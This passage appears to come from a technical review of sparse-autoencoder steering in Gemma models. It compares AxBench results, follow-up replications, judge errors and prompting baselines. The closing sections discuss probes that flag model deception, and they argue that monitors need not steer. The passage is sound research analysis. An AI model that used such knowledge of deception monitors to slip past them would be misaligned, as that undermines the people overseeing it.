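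A latent can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another, in layer 22, promotes words for hair and has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In samples of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues found that high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and that few latents had both.

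The first steering test counted how many of a latent's top 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular because the output score also measures whether the latent promotes those 20 tokens. AxBench gives better evidence because its judge checks the text for the concept itself.

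| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

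Arad and colleagues report that their filter makes SAE steering two to three times better, but they compare it with the original AxBench result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter improves the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Most of the reported gain at layer 31 came from repeating the experiment, since the unfiltered run already scored higher than the original. They suggest that their sample of instructions or the instability of the judge may explain this difference.

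The same problem affects the paper's claim that SAEs are the best activation-based method at layer 31. ReFT-r1's score there comes from the original experiment, and if a new run more than doubled the score of unfiltered SAE latents, it might also have raised ReFT-r1's. The paper also puts the filtered latents at 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's score, and the filtered latents reach 87% of ReFT-r1's.

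The filter removes concepts along with latents, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the other averages. If it kept 40% of the concepts and a user couldn't steer the rest, counting those as zero would reduce the score at layer 20 from 0.546 to 0.22. The filter helps find latents that steer well, but it can't supply one for a concept the user has already chosen.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. An SAE can split one concept across several latents. The study finds that latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and it suggests adding them to the ones chosen by correlation. A detector's direction could then help select latents even when the detector itself steers poorly.

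### New labels for old latents

A latent may also appear to steer badly because its label is wrong. If its description mentions baseball but the latent makes the model write about medals, the judge will give it a concept score of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on topics from cooking to law. They matched latents to tags by calibrated F1, kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, and took the 50 best matches.

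They then clamped these latents in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the average overall score was close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below the score for prompting, which had also improved with the new labels. On the concept score alone, the gap between SAE steering and prompting mostly closed. This suggests that the latents bring the right topic into the text and that much of the gap in the overall score comes from worse fluency or less relevant answers.

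To avoid overfitting, they tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, then also tested it on the other layer and four more forums. The comparison with LoRA is weaker because they took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts. These simpler tags helped prompting, so they might have helped LoRA too. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs.

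The two replies disagree about what improves SAE steering. Arad and colleagues credit the output score, but removing it made Jørgensen and Hansen's results only modestly worse. To their surprise, latents chosen only for matching a tag still tended to produce text about that tag. In AxBench, choosing latents by their match with labelled texts brought no improvement.

The difference may come from how each paper pairs concepts with latents. AxBench starts with a concept and looks for the best latent, even if no latent fits well. Jørgensen and Hansen search all combinations of latents and tags and keep the 50 that fit best. Their result is good evidence that some latents both detect and steer a concept, but weaker evidence about whether an SAE will have such a latent for the concept a team needs.

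### Noise in the strength and errors by the judge

AxBench chooses the steering strength using only five instructions, so the choice is noisy. Suppose the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, and one strength has a true average of 0.6 and another 0.4. If the errors are independent, the worse strength will score higher about a third of the time. With 15 instructions, this falls to about a fifth. Prompting has no strength to choose, so these mistakes don't lower its score.

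Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 steering strengths and used repeated cross-validation, choosing the strength on 15 answers and testing it on the other 5. They present choosing a separate strength for each latent as another improvement, but Wu and colleagues describe doing this for every concept too, so the clearer difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used more answers.

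When Wu and colleagues asked the judge for a single rating, a missing concept usually didn't lower the rating as long as the answer followed the instruction. They got more reliable scores by using three separate prompts and asking for an explanation before each score.

However, the prompt for the instruct score limits the judge to considering whether the answer and the instruction have the same topic, not whether the answer is informative. A steered model could explain natural selection incorrectly and still score 2, so a high overall score doesn't show that steering has left the model's abilities intact. To test that, researchers would have to give the steered model questions with known answers.

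One of AxBench's published examples has puzzling scores. The researchers asked about natural selection while steering ReFT-r1 towards enjoyable experiences, and the model wrote about picnics, laughter and sunshine. The heading describes the answer as fluent but irrelevant, yet it scored 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. The previous example has the same scores, so this may be a copying error. If not, the judge reversed the two scores.

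Jørgensen and Hansen list four answers that they think the judge misread. For example, when they steered towards "cavalry", the model added a sentence about a horse to an answer about a chicken, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A concept score of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1. In the other three examples, correcting the concept score alone would leave the overall score at 0, because another score is also 0.

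If the judge wrongly gave a zero to the same share of each method's successful answers, all the averages would shrink by the same factor and the ranking wouldn't change. The ranking could change only if the judge made this mistake more often with some methods than with others. This could happen because GPT-4o-mini both writes the prompts for the prompting baseline and scores the answers, so it may recognise the concept more easily when Gemma follows GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of it. In a small trial, Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish bachelor's students rate answers. The students gave higher ratings than the judge on some of the scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured a method. A larger trial would need to compare human and model ratings separately for each method.

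### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. Steering, by contrast, changes activations in a way that did not occur during training. They describe steering as controlled damage and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

Prompting is still the right baseline for someone who wants to control a model. A company that wants a chatbot to mention a topic cares about the answers, and the chatbot can already follow instructions. AxBench's prompting baseline is strong because GPT-4o-mini writes a detailed prompt for each concept and may include examples. Prompting's average score rises from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on the more capable Gemma-2-9B, while the score for steering with ReFT-r1 falls from 0.57 to 0.52.

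AxBench doesn't test some possible advantages of steering over prompting. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, and that prompts don't show how a model represents a concept. A team that needs protection against hostile users should compare steering and prompting under attacks, because scores on harmless instructions don't predict how well either method resists them.

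The right controls for testing whether a direction has a causal effect are random directions and directions for other concepts, scaled to the same length as the direction being tested. Prompting is a poor baseline for this purpose because a prompt may work much better than a direction even if both change the output through the same representation. If adding a "rivers" direction makes a model mention rivers in 30% of its answers and adding random directions does so in 1%, the "rivers" direction has a specific effect, even if a prompt would reach 95%.

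### Does a detector have to steer?

A detector needs a test such as steering if researchers claim that the model uses the representation it found, or if they want to use the detector to control the model. A probe that flags deception doesn't give a developer a way to reduce it. Jørgensen and Hansen also value steering as a check on labels. If amplifying a latent makes the model write about the label's topic, the latent and label are less likely to have matched only because of a shortcut in the dataset.

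Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, because strong steering can produce an effect through activation values that never occur in ordinary text. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the direction is a good detector. For example, the latent for hair has a clear effect on the output, but the tokens that activate it most are not words for hair.

To support a causal claim about the model's usual behaviour, researchers also need to remove the direction from the model's activations in cases where it is already deceptive, and check whether it becomes honest while its other abilities stay the same. AxBench only tests whether methods can add a concept.

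Failure to steer the model is also weak evidence that it doesn't use the concept. The researchers may have chosen the wrong steering strength or a layer after the one where the model uses the information. They may also have used the detector's direction when they needed the signal's direction. Or the model may represent the concept in several directions, so that changing one has little effect.

Requiring a monitor's detector to also steer the model can even be harmful. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located before cutting, with a brain–computer interface, which only has to read a patient's mental state accurately. A monitor is like the interface. In their second example, the signal direction would catch 45% of positives at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best detector would catch 94%, so a team that insisted on the direction that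 steers more cleanly would miss about half the attacks it could have caught.

Steering may be worth testing even for a detector used only as a monitor, because a detector that relies on a feature the model needs in order to deceive would plausibly handle distribution shift better than one that relies on a shortcut. None of these steering experiments tests this, and a team will learn more from a direct test on shifted data than from a steering score.
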